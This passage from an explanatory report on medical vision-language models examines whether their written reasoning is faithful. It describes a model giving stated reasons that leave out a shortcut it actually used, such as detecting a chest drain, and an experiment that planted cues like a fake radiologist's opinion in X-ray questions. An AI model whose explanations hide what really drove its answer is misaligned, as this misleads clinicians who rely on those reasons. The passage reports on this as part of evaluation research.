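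The result also depended on how the researchers presented the text. When they labelled the same edited text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. The stronger version of the test requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital usually couldn't run it on a commercial product. LLaVA-Med is built on a small language model, and larger systems may behave differently.

A model could get a perfect score even if its written reasons left out a shortcut it had used. For example, it might write "collapsed lung" because it detected a chest drain, then answer consistently with that sentence. The test would count those reasons as faithful. In an experiment described by Bhowal and colleagues, Moll and colleagues looked for hidden influences more directly. They added cues to chest X-ray questions, such as a fake radiologist's opinion, and checked whether the written reasons mentioned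 them. They found that accuracy and the quality of the explanation did not go together.

Having a model write out its reasons can also lower its accuracy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. The researchers suggest that the models misread subtle details at the start and that the later steps make the error worse.

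One remedy is to tie each step of the reasoning to a place in the image. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,000 medical images in which experts used boxes to mark the region for each step, and models trained on them linked their reasons to the right regions more accurately. But agreement with an expert's box measures plausibility, as it does for heat maps. To find out whether the answer depends on the boxed region, researchers would still have to change that region and run the model again.
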